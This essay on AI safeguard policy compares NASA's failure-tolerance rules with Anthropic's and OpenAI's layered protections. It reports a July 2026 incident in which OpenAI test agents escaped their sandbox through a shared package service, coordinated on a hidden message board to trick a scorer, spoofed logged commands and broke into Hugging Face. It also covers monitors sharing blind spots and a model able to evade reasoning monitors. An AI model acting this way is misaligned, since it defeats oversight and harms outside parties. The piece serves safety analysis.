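This forecast depends on how quickly Anthropic repairs its safeguards. If a new public jailbreak appeared every 30 days, the company would have to close each one within three to six days to match its forecast. It wrote that it could often adjust the classifiers in one to ten days. If each repair took ten days, a jailbreak would be available a third of the time. In a study of about 16,000 prompts, retraining on earlier attacks reduced the success rate of later ones from 11 percent to 0.53 percent, although the classifiers also blocked harmless biology questions more often. As on the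 Space Station, quick repair can reduce the risk more than adding another layer would.

### OpenAI's threshold for each safeguard

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives a procedure for choosing safeguards. The company first identifies the plausible ways a model could cause severe harm in a particular deployment. It then chooses safeguards for each one, decides how to measure each safeguard's performance, and sets an "efficacy threshold" that the safeguard must reach. The framework includes examples of safeguards but warns against treating them as a definitive checklist.

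OpenAI collects the results in a Safeguards Report, which matches each route to harm with its safeguards, gives evidence that they work and assesses the remaining risk. A model with "High" capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model with "Critical" capability, the next level up, also needs them during development.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no general figure for how small the remaining risk must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, approves of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". An efficacy threshold partly addresses this by requiring a figure for each safeguard, but OpenAI chooses that figure itself for each deployment.

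Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) organizes the company's protections into four layers: alignment (training the model to behave as intended), sandboxing (restricting what it can access), safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. During training, when OpenAI knows less about how a model will behave, it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring. Alignment becomes more important once the model has wider access to the world.

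At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for that model's capabilities and access. This resembles NASA's practice of setting fault tolerance for each reference mission, since the same model may need more protection in one setting than in another. The sandbox has several barriers of its own, including limits on the model's privileges, virtual machines and a network cut off from the internet, so a reviewer could count it as one layer or as three.

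More monitoring takes more computing power, much as a backup on a spacecraft adds mass. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. A company therefore has a reason to ask how much safety each new layer adds, as Orion's designers did.

### What a safety case has to show

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment. Developers should be able to explain why a system does not pose unacceptable risk.

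The *Preparedness Framework* gives examples of the main claims OpenAI might make in such an argument. If the risk is malicious users, OpenAI might claim that the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch misuse before it does unacceptable damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. If the risk is a misaligned model, one that might cause harm without anyone asking it to, OpenAI might claim that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause the harm, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that overseers would stop it, or that it has no means of acting on the outside world.

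Each claim needs its own evidence. If OpenAI relied on monitoring, for example, it would have to show how often the monitors detect misuse and how quickly someone acts on the warning. If it relied on the model's lack of ability, it would need tests in which people tried hard to get the model to show that ability, and some assurance that the model was not deliberately underperforming.

A safety case can conclude that a system needs no safeguard layers because the model is too weak to do the harm. Anthropic expects the first arguments about sabotage by AI systems to be of this kind. As models improve, it expects developers to need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring, and evidence about the model's abilities and tendencies. Requiring the same number of layers for every model would add unnecessary ones to weak models and might still leave strong models with too few.

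The disadvantage of relying on an argument is that a reviewer has to judge its quality, which is harder than checking whether a second valve exists. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly over what counts as a good assessment of risk. OpenAI has introduced safety cases as a new process and says its requirements slow releases, so it evidently expects them to do more than document decisions it has already made.

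### How the documents combine the rules

A policy can list or count layers, set a target for how well the safeguards must perform together, or require a safety case. Most of the companies' documents do more than one. In the table, "safety case" includes any required argument or report about whether the safeguards are sufficient, even if the company does not use that name.

| Document | Count or list of layers | Target for the whole | Safety case |
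|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, level 3 plan (2024) | Four layers, non-binding | None | None |
| Anthropic, level 3 safeguards report (2025) | A "series" of layers, no number | Robust to persistent misuse, judged mostly qualitatively | An argument against seven criteria |
| Anthropic, scaling policy (2026) | A list of current protections to maintain or improve | No significant increase in the chance of catastrophe, no figure | A "strong argument" |
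| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Examples only | Severe harm "sufficiently" minimized, with a threshold for each safeguard | A Safeguards Report |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Four layers | Combined protections sufficient for the model's capabilities and access | Safety cases |

The targets are mostly stated in words, such as "sufficient" and "significantly more likely", rather than numbers. These terms indicate what a reviewer should consider, but two reviewers could read the same evidence and disagree about whether a model passes. NASA's risk limit of 1 in 200 for a Station mission was hard to verify, but a company that estimated its risk at 1 in 150 would know it had missed the limit.

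### Do the layers have to be independent?

Defence in depth works best when an attack that gets through one layer still has to overcome the next. The Anthropic and OpenAI policies encourage this, but they don't set a test for whether layers are independent or a limit on the share of failures that layers may have in common.

OpenAI sets a threshold for each safeguard, but the combined protection also depends on how often the safeguards fail together. Suppose three safeguards each stop 90 percent of attempts. If they fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. If the same attempts defeat all of them, one in 10 does. If 10 percent of each safeguard's failures come from a cause shared by all three, the beta-factor formula used for spacecraft gives about one in 93. The safeguards would meet the same individual thresholds in all three cases. The separate assessment of remaining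 risk could reveal the difference, but only if the assessors consider shared failures.

Some provisions do address particular shared causes of failure. The *Preparedness Framework* covers models that might undermine their safeguards, for instance by colluding with the AI systems that oversee them or planting weaknesses in the safeguards' code. If OpenAI finds that a model with High or Critical capability can or tends to do such things, the argument for its safeguards must still hold. Anthropic asks developers to consider that very capable AI systems might have manipulated the evidence about their safety. Such manipulation could make every layer look sound at once.

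Anthropic's safeguards report also analyzes ways to bypass several layers of safeguards at once. Someone who stole the model's weights could run it without the company's classifiers, monitoring or access controls. The report mentions "diverse approaches" to filtering, such as simple text matching or classifiers that examine the model's internal activity, as possible additions if jailbreaks became too common. These would be dissimilar backups in NASA's sense, but Anthropic gave them only as examples and did not commit to using them.

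The FAA treats multiple failures as one unless the designer can show they are independent. Neither company has adopted an equivalent rule for its safeguards, so either can list two separately without first showing that the same trick won't defeat both.

### Who decides that the safeguards are enough?

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide whether its risk assessment is adequate. The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But they must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the danger already posed by other companies' models.

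Anthropic must also get an outside review when a report covers models that can automate much of AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers publish their opinion of the reasoning, but they cannot block a release.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

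NASA's Technical Authorities don't depend on a program for their funding, but at both AI companies the people with the final say on a release run the business that benefits from it. NASA's arrangement can still fail when the agency badly wants a vehicle to fly, as it did with Starliner, so the companies' arrangement deserves at least as much suspicion.

Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and which arguments are adequate. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed shared standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December, they want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability limit. The criteria for crossing the first limit would focus on whether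 people can still monitor the model. As reported, the proposal sets no required number of safeguard layers and doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

The proposed limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal code.

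## Do AI safeguards fail independently of one another?

The evidence suggests that AI safeguards often don't fail independently. Language models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, several common training methods share weaknesses, and in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents got past two barriers through one shared service. But these findings don't give a beta factor, the share of failures that layers have in common, for any particular AI system's safeguards. The July incident also produced some evidence that extra layers can help a good deal.

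### What could defeat several safeguards at once

AI safeguards can share a design, as the Shuttle's four main computers did. A company may build its filters and monitors from the base model they protect, or train them on much of the same data. If that base model cannot recognize a certain kind of dangerous request, the refusal-trained model and the filter may both miss it. A monitor may also overlook errors in a closely related model because it makes the same ones.

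Safeguards can also share infrastructure, such as servers, passwords or a log that several monitors read. If one team tests every layer with the same set of attacks, all the layers may pass and then fail against an attack missing from that set.

These causes have counterparts in spacecraft, but spacecraft have no counterpart to a person or model that searches for an input that defeats every layer. If three independent layers each stop 90 percent of attempts, someone who makes 1,000 different attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and can then reuse the method that worked. Adding a fourth, equally effective layer would reduce that chance to about 10 percent. Cutting the person off after ten attempts would reduce it to 1 percent with only three layers.

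### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On the Helm leaderboard, which had results for 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33 percent of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

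Some of these matches may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. But on the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company matched about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Using another company's model as a monitor might therefore reduce the overlap in errors without eliminating it.

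The overlap matters when one model checks another's work, because a model acting as judge will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Their simulation of hiring comes closer to testing whether many layers fail together. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model picked at random. If 20 firms had ranked the applicants independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interviews. With the language models, about 20 percent received none. Some of them were probably weak applicants whom every firm should have rejected, and some firms happened to use the same model, so the difference isn't all shared error. Still, a calculation that assumed independence would have underestimated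 the share of applicants without interviews by a factor of about 60.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap. For simple yes-or-no decisions, it reduces to:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Independent models score 0, and models that always agree score 1.

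For example, suppose two monitors each judge 90 percent of cases correctly. If they are independent, they agree on 82 percent of cases and are both wrong on 1 percent. If they instead agree on 91 percent, κ is 0.5 and they are both wrong on 5.5 percent. The second monitor then catches only 45 percent of the first one's mistakes, rather than 90 percent.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because the more similar models also tended to be more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge accepted 71 percent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67 percent of those from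 a Llama model, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model got 41 percent right and the Llama model 51 percent.

The researchers also sorted 130 models into groups of similar accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, today's models share more of their errors than the models in these experiments did.

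It is uncertain how far these results apply to deployed safeguards. Both teams relied heavily on multiple-choice questions, but companies train classifiers specifically to spot dangerous content, so a classifier may make different mistakes from the model it protects. The leaderboard figures from Kim and colleagues also cover only cases where both models are wrong, and don't show how often that happens. The results are a good reason to doubt that two AI safeguards are independent, but they don't justify using 60 percent in the beta-factor formula.

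### Training methods with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether methods of making models behave as intended would fail under the same conditions. They compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's judgments. All three were vulnerable to the same five conditions:

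- a model's abilities grow too far or too suddenly for its trainers to keep up
- the model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned
- later training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave more widely
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it
- the model behaves well in training but differently in new situations

The two methods that use AI supervision were also vulnerable to collusion between models. A company that used all three methods and counted them as three layers would therefore overstate its protection.

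Other combinations looked better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and change the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Together, the two methods covered almost all the conditions, although dangerous behavior in new situations remained a problem for both. Nobody had shown that debate worked in a leading model, so the better coverage was partly theoretical.

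Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reasoned about each technique and did not measure failures, so their results don't show how likely the five conditions are. They also left out monitoring and other controls on a finished model, which make up most of the layers that Anthropic and OpenAI list. Their analysis is a stronger argument against counting training methods as separate safeguards than against relying on both training and monitoring.

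### How agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure its models' ability to exploit software flaws. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that each agent ran in a sandbox without direct internet access. Agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted. From 8 July, they exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used stolen credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break into its servers.

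METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of the AI-testing organization's staff and a Redwood Research researcher, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They were mostly looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

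| Protection | What happened | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Block on internet access | It stopped one agent's direct attempt, but agents got out through Artifactory. | Artifactory |
| Separation between agents | Agents left messages for one another in the names of Artifactory directories. | Artifactory |
| Sandbox around each agent | Two agents gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. | None identified |
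| Training to stay within the task | Agents recognized that the attack was out of bounds and joined it anyway. | Earlier training had rewarded similar behavior, some of it through Artifactory. |
| Alerts and human response | Staff investigated early alerts but let the tests continue or resume. | Decisions by staff |
| Filters, the usual product instructions and automatic review of risky actions | OpenAI ran the tests without them. | The test setup |

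The internet block and the separation between agents were nominally two barriers, but both depended on Artifactory, much like backup systems of different designs that share a single power conduit.

The dependence remained after OpenAI repaired Artifactory. Agents had taken control of it in June, and OpenAI brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July. The company resumed its tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July through a different flaw. The repair had closed one route through the shared service, but agents could still reach the service.

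The failure of containment also contributed to the failure of training. OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the attack when agents already had a message board and a way onto the internet through Artifactory. In one training run, the model probed out-of-bounds infrastructure increasingly often and was sometimes rewarded for it. By July, the model was more likely to test the barriers because earlier barriers had failed. The beta-factor model has no term for one layer's failure weakening another over time.

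Impossible tasks led many agents toward the same behavior. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined the attack once it began. A safety argument that relied on most agents refusing to join, or reporting the others, would have failed badly.

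Agents also shared what they found. When one discovered working credentials, it posted them for the rest, so one success could help hundreds of others. This makes a large group of agents much more dangerous than the same number of isolated ones.

The human response failed for a different reason and shared no technical flaw with the other layers. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test that was using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary, though stopping it could have prevented the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

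OpenAI concluded that every security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls. It has since removed Artifactory from that research environment and begun using two separate layers of network isolation. Most of what is publicly known about which safeguards failed comes from OpenAI, because the agreed scope of METR's investigation excluded how well the safeguards worked.

### Checking a model with its relative

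METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so it relied on AI agents to read them. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model used by about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack. METR reports that the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that reviewed the case did not clearly call this deceptive. METR then asked another analysis agent to review it, which suggested that the first analysis might have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the change. The second check added little because it had the same bias as the first.

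METR did not notice the model lying, but was not confident it would have detected a lie. Without the model, METR could not have investigated so much material in the time it had. This is a realistic reason for companies to use closely related monitors despite the risk.

The transcripts were another possible point of shared failure, because a false transcript can mislead every monitor that relies on it. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained "spoofed" commands, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the cases it found were small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two reports cover different logs or different runs.

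The agents showed little interest in falsifying their written reasoning, however, and often wrote in it that they wanted to trick the scorer. A monitor that read the reasoning could have caught agents whose recorded actions looked innocent. For these models, monitoring reasoning and monitoring actions would probably have failed in different ways, as defence in depth requires.

### How much would the missing layers have helped?

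After the incident, OpenAI tested several protections that the agents had run without. In preliminary experiments, running the models with the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product reduced their tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of up to about 100. OpenAI also tested its automatic reviewer, a separate model that checks risky actions before they happen, on runs from the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

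OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Staff could then have stopped the tests in time if they had taken this alert more seriously than the one in June.

These are substantial gains over the setup that failed, but OpenAI is reporting on its own safeguards and knew what kind of attack to look for. It also reports each layer's gains separately, so the results don't show how well the layers would work together. Suppose the product's instructions prevent 99 percent of attacks and the reviewer catches 90 percent of the attacks it sees. If the two fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets through. But the attacks that get past the instructions may be unusually hard to recognize. If the reviewer catches only half of those, one in 200 gets through. That is half as many as with the instructions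 alone, but five times as many as if the two failed independently.

### A layer that weakened between models

A safeguard can also weaken when a company changes the model. On 26 August, OpenAI published a plan in response to the incident that included much wider monitoring of its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. On 3 September, its system card for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in how well such monitoring works compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

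The decrease means that the model's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehavior, according to the OpenAI definition quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI measured the amount of evidence both under normal conditions and when it gave the model an incentive to evade the monitors. It concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. That conclusion rests largely on tests in which the model was instructed to evade them, and OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text.

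OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Better behavior can compensate for weaker monitoring, but only up to a point. If a new model broke the rules half as often but the monitor missed 20 percent of violations instead of 5 percent, twice as many violations would go undetected, even though the company had the same number of layers.

Training and monitoring may also become less independent. Forkast reports that a measure of a model's control over its written reasoning rose from 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 percent for Astra. A model with more control can more easily leave out incriminating details, though Forkast describes the increase as an improvement. If a fault in training led such a model to break a restriction, the same fault might lead it to omit the evidence, so both safeguards would fail together.

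Forkast links the less legible reasoning to Astra's architecture, which passes information repeatedly through parts of the network before producing text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer follow the models' reasoning at all. Reasoning monitors at several companies could then fail for the same reason, even if each company had built its own.

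## What could an AI policy take from NASA's rule?

An AI policy could, like NASA's rule, set a low minimum for every system and require a reasoned case for whether more is needed. The minimum for AI would be that the failure of any one safeguard must not lead to a catastrophe. For each model and each way of using it, the developer would also have to show whether tolerating one failure is enough and why the safeguards would not all fail together. Anthropic and OpenAI already promise a reasoned case of some kind, but neither has committed to a minimum.

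Nobody seems to have published a comparison between AI safeguards and NASA's human-rating rule, so the proposal is an inference from NASA's experience, not a position that specialists have argued for. Several writers have made related comparisons, mostly with aircraft.

### Related comparisons

The closest parallel comes from Bloomfield and Rushby, who work on the assurance of safety-critical systems. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they describe how engineers establish that an aircraft is safe, including the rule that no single fault may be catastrophic, and examine how much of this AI developers do. The company and government frameworks they reviewed relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself. None mentioned diverse backups or defense in depth, though Anthropic and OpenAI now describe several layers of safeguards. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding either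 a second system of a different design or a simpler, well-tested "guard" that checks the AI's behavior as it runs.

*GURU* (2026), a paper on AI for mission-critical engineering, reports that civil aviation guidance and spacecraft research have arrived at much the same safeguards for learned components: an independently designed monitor, hard limits and a person watching. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) includes fault tolerance among the qualities that AI researchers should borrow from aviation and other safety-critical industries. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) says that AI governance lacks the verifiable risk limits that aviation has.

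Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the beta-factor model to AI systems that audit other AI systems. They find that, as with valves, adding similar auditors can reduce the chance of failure only to a certain level. They assumed most of their figures, so their results show how shared failures would affect auditing but not how common those failures are.

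### Translating the rule

NASA requires a design to tolerate one failure for each catastrophic hazard. An AI policy could require the same for each route to catastrophe, such as a novice asking for help with a biological weapon or an agent breaking out of its sandbox. To test this, a reviewer could switch off one safeguard at a time and attack what remains. A whole safeguard can realistically fail, as when Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on some contractor traffic for about 11 months.

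However, safeguards can also fail partially. A filter that misses one harmful request in 20 may be working as its designers expected. If another filter breaks down, this one will still let some harmful requests through, so the policy would also need to limit how much the remaining safeguards may miss.

AI developers have an easier task in another respect, because most AI services can refuse a request or shut down safely. A spacecraft has to keep working to bring its crew home, so an extra block on a valve can kill them. An extra AI filter uses computing power and blocks some harmless questions, but it rarely endangers anyone unless the AI is running something like a power grid.

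NASA gives no credit for emergency equipment, because crews cannot rely on it to prevent the event that starts the catastrophe. By the same logic, an AI policy would count a filter that blocks a dangerous answer, but not a plan for cleaning up after an attack. Monitoring would count only if people could act on it in time, just as NASA accepts a software restart that finishes before the hazard takes effect. A review the next day might stop a weapons project that needs months of advice, but not a cyberattack that takes an hour. The time allowed has to include the human response. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but its staff let the tests continue.

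Predicting when harm will begin is harder for an AI system than for a spacecraft. Engineers can calculate how long a cabin will stay cool after a pump fails, but nobody can take back a dangerous answer once an AI model has given it, and someone may use it years later.

NASA also wants backups that are dissimilar and separated. One of its examples for flight software is a backup built from separate requirements with no shared code. The AI equivalent might be a filter built on a different base model, with its own servers and logs. A control that uses no AI model, such as limiting access to verified laboratories, would be more clearly dissimilar. A human reviewer who sees only an AI-written summary of an agent's actions depends on the AI that wrote it, just as a crew member depends on a faulty program if the manual controls run through it.

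*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that different models can also fail together because they rely on the same faulty evidence, such as a corrupted database. Nobody can trace everything that two models learned from overlapping text the way an engineer can find a shared power conduit on a drawing. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how often AI checkers make the same error, instead of assuming that checkers with different names or suppliers are diverse.

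Some AI hazards have no practical backup. Once someone has stolen a model's weights, the model's training is the only remaining safeguard against misuse. A developer could treat this hazard as NASA treats a pressure tank, by testing whether skilled people can restore dangerous abilities to a copy of the model and protecting the weights more heavily if they can. However, no one has a measure of attack strength that would let a tester apply 1.4 times the expected load. NASA does not accept careful development alone as a control for shared software failures, so it would be odd to cite its treatment of tanks as a reason to trust a carefully trained model.

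Orion's designers put second backups where the estimated risk was greatest. AI developers could do the same by giving more protection to models with dangerous abilities or long unsupervised tasks. But attackers, unlike space debris, move to the weakest point. In one case that Ghanem and Al-Bander model, an outside firm audits an AI agent using another agent from the same model family. The audit catches 90 percent of altered records but only 8.9 percent of each of three other kinds of fault. An attacker who could choose the fault could therefore face a detection rate of 8.9 percent rather than the average of 29 percent. A developer should look at the worst-protected route as well as the average.

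NASA's rule also requires approval by people whose funding does not come from the program. For AI, this would mean a reviewer with access to the system and the power to refuse a release. Ghanem and Al-Bander give their highest grade for this kind of independence to auditors that a third party appoints and pays. In most outside audits of algorithms today, the company under audit pays the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander also want a named person, never an AI system, to sign the audit opinion.

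When a hazard has no backup, the director of the Johnson Space Center accepts the risk on the crew's behalf. This arrangement would also be hard to reproduce for AI, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm members of the public, who have no such representative. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may come closest, but it normally learns of a decision after it has been made.

### Two filters or three?

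Consider a company choosing between two ways to block harmful requests. It can use three similar filters, perhaps built on the same base model, or two filters of different designs. Every filter misses 5 percent of harmful requests. The similar filters have 30 percent of their misses in common and the dissimilar ones only 3 percent. These figures are hypothetical, but the beta-factor formula shows what would follow from them:

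Three similar filters: (0.70 × 0.05)³ + 0.30 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0150

Two dissimilar filters: (0.97 × 0.05)² + 0.03 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0039

The three similar filters miss about 1.5 percent of harmful requests, compared with about 0.4 percent for the two dissimilar ones. A rule requiring three layers would therefore exclude the better design. If all the filters failed independently, three would miss only a twentieth as many requests as two.

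For a similar reason, Dung and Mai think researchers should often prefer a technique that shares few failures with the others, even if it fails more often by itself.

The two filters have to be dissimilar for this to work, but they remain the better choice until they share about 27 percent of their misses. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, gives a range of roughly 0.5 to 5 percent for the share of failures that diverse programmable equipment has in common. Three percent is therefore a reasonable figure for conventional engineering.

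It may be far too low for AI models. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study of nine AI judges from seven model families, which together were worth only about two independent judges. If ρ is the correlation between judges' mistakes, n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For nine judges to be worth two, ρ has to be about 0.44, and at that correlation no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.3. If each judge is wrong 10 percent of the time, this corresponds to a β of up to 46 percent. Two filters that shared 46 percent of their misses would miss 2.4 percent of harmful requests, so the three similar filters would be better after all. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat the figure as indicative only, because the judges were rating text, not auditing a system.

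All these percentages are less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying, and the better design then loses nearly all its advantage. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly get past the three similar filters and has a 98 percent chance of getting past the two dissimilar ones.

Real attackers can do better than this, because they learn from each refusal and look for the requests the filters handle worst. If each of the dissimilar filters missed half the requests in some obscure language, and half of those misses were shared, the pair would let through 31 percent of such requests. The miss rate and β therefore depend on who makes the requests as well as on the filters.

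Spacecraft designers usually treat malicious attacks separately from fault tolerance. According to DIN Media, a publisher of technical standards, one specification for failure tolerance in suborbital vehicles explicitly excludes malfunctions caused by malicious attacks on software. An AI policy would have to cover such attacks, because deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers it is meant to control.

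### The case for a simple count

The best argument for counting safeguards is that AI developers lack the information a more flexible rule requires. When NASA relaxed its rule, its engineers had failure records for many kinds of equipment, designs that would stay fixed for years, and reference missions that defined what a vehicle had to do. AI developers have no validated rates for catastrophic failures. They replace their models often, and people use the same model for many purposes.

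Bloomfield and Rushby share some of these concerns. They write that hazard analysis is difficult when nobody knows where a general-purpose model will be used, and that current tests of such models give very low confidence. They also think that adding a second system of a different design would probably make an AI system much safer, but that how much safer is very hard to say.

The problem may get worse as AI improves. The essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could, for example, found and run a company by itself. High-reliability engineers start by specifying exactly what a device should do and under what conditions. Nobody could do that for an AI whose job is to invent new kinds of business. The essay still calls the engineers' practices "the bare minimum" for a system that has to work the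 first time, and concludes that researchers need to find a way to apply them.

If nobody can trust the analysis, a count may be the only rule an outsider can check. A regulator can check whether a company runs four safeguards without knowing how often each one fails. A count also puts the burden of proof on the developer. *RS Classic* (2010), a blog post about NASA's change, points out that the two-failure rule had made designers provide redundancy or justify each omission. And estimates can be badly wrong when the people making them want a program to go ahead, as happened with the Shuttle.

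If nobody checks what counts as a separate safeguard, a company could raise its total by adding copies. It could split one classifier into an input filter and an output filter, or run the same model twice with different instructions, and report two layers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar danger when AI systems based on the same model write, defend and test a program.

Copies can also create false confidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander model a company that checks an AI agent with an internal audit team, a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs. In the model, the company finds and reports only 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle detect. The result assumes that the two agents share 90 percent of their misses and that the team reports 60 percent of what it finds. Even if those figures are too pessimistic, a simple count would credit the company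 with three checks regardless of how many misses the agents share or how much the team reports.

Counting safeguards still requires judgment, because someone has to identify the hazards the count applies to. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the safety process had not dealt with the danger of one faulty angle-of-attack sensor. Aviation already had a rule against designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, but it could not protect passengers from a hazard that the analysis had misjudged.

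Defenders of counting safeguards can reply that regulators should define a layer more strictly. Two safeguards could count as one if they use the same base model, run on the same servers or depend on the same log. A reviewer could check this from a list of components, without knowing any failure rates. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a similar test for auditors. If a company does not disclose what an AI auditor is built on, they cap the auditor's grade for technical independence at one out of three.

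This is a good reply, and it would stop the easiest ways of gaming a count. But a reviewer who looks for shared components is already doing a simple dependence analysis. The test would also miss unlisted weaknesses, since systems that share no components may still fail on the same difficult inputs.

### Three possible rules

A policy could require a fixed count, a minimum combined with a dependence analysis, or a full safety case.

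| Rule | What people need to know | Who can verify it | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed count, such as four layers | What counts as a layer, and whether each one is running | An outsider with basic access to the system | Split one safeguard into several, or add weak copies |
| One tolerated failure, plus a dependence analysis | What the safeguards share, and how often they miss the same attacks | A technical reviewer with access to components and tests | Hide shared components, or test only attacks that the safeguards handle well |
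| Full safety case | The routes to harm, the evidence for each safeguard and the remaining risk | Experts with broad access and time to challenge the argument | Choose favorable assumptions, or leave out awkward scenarios |

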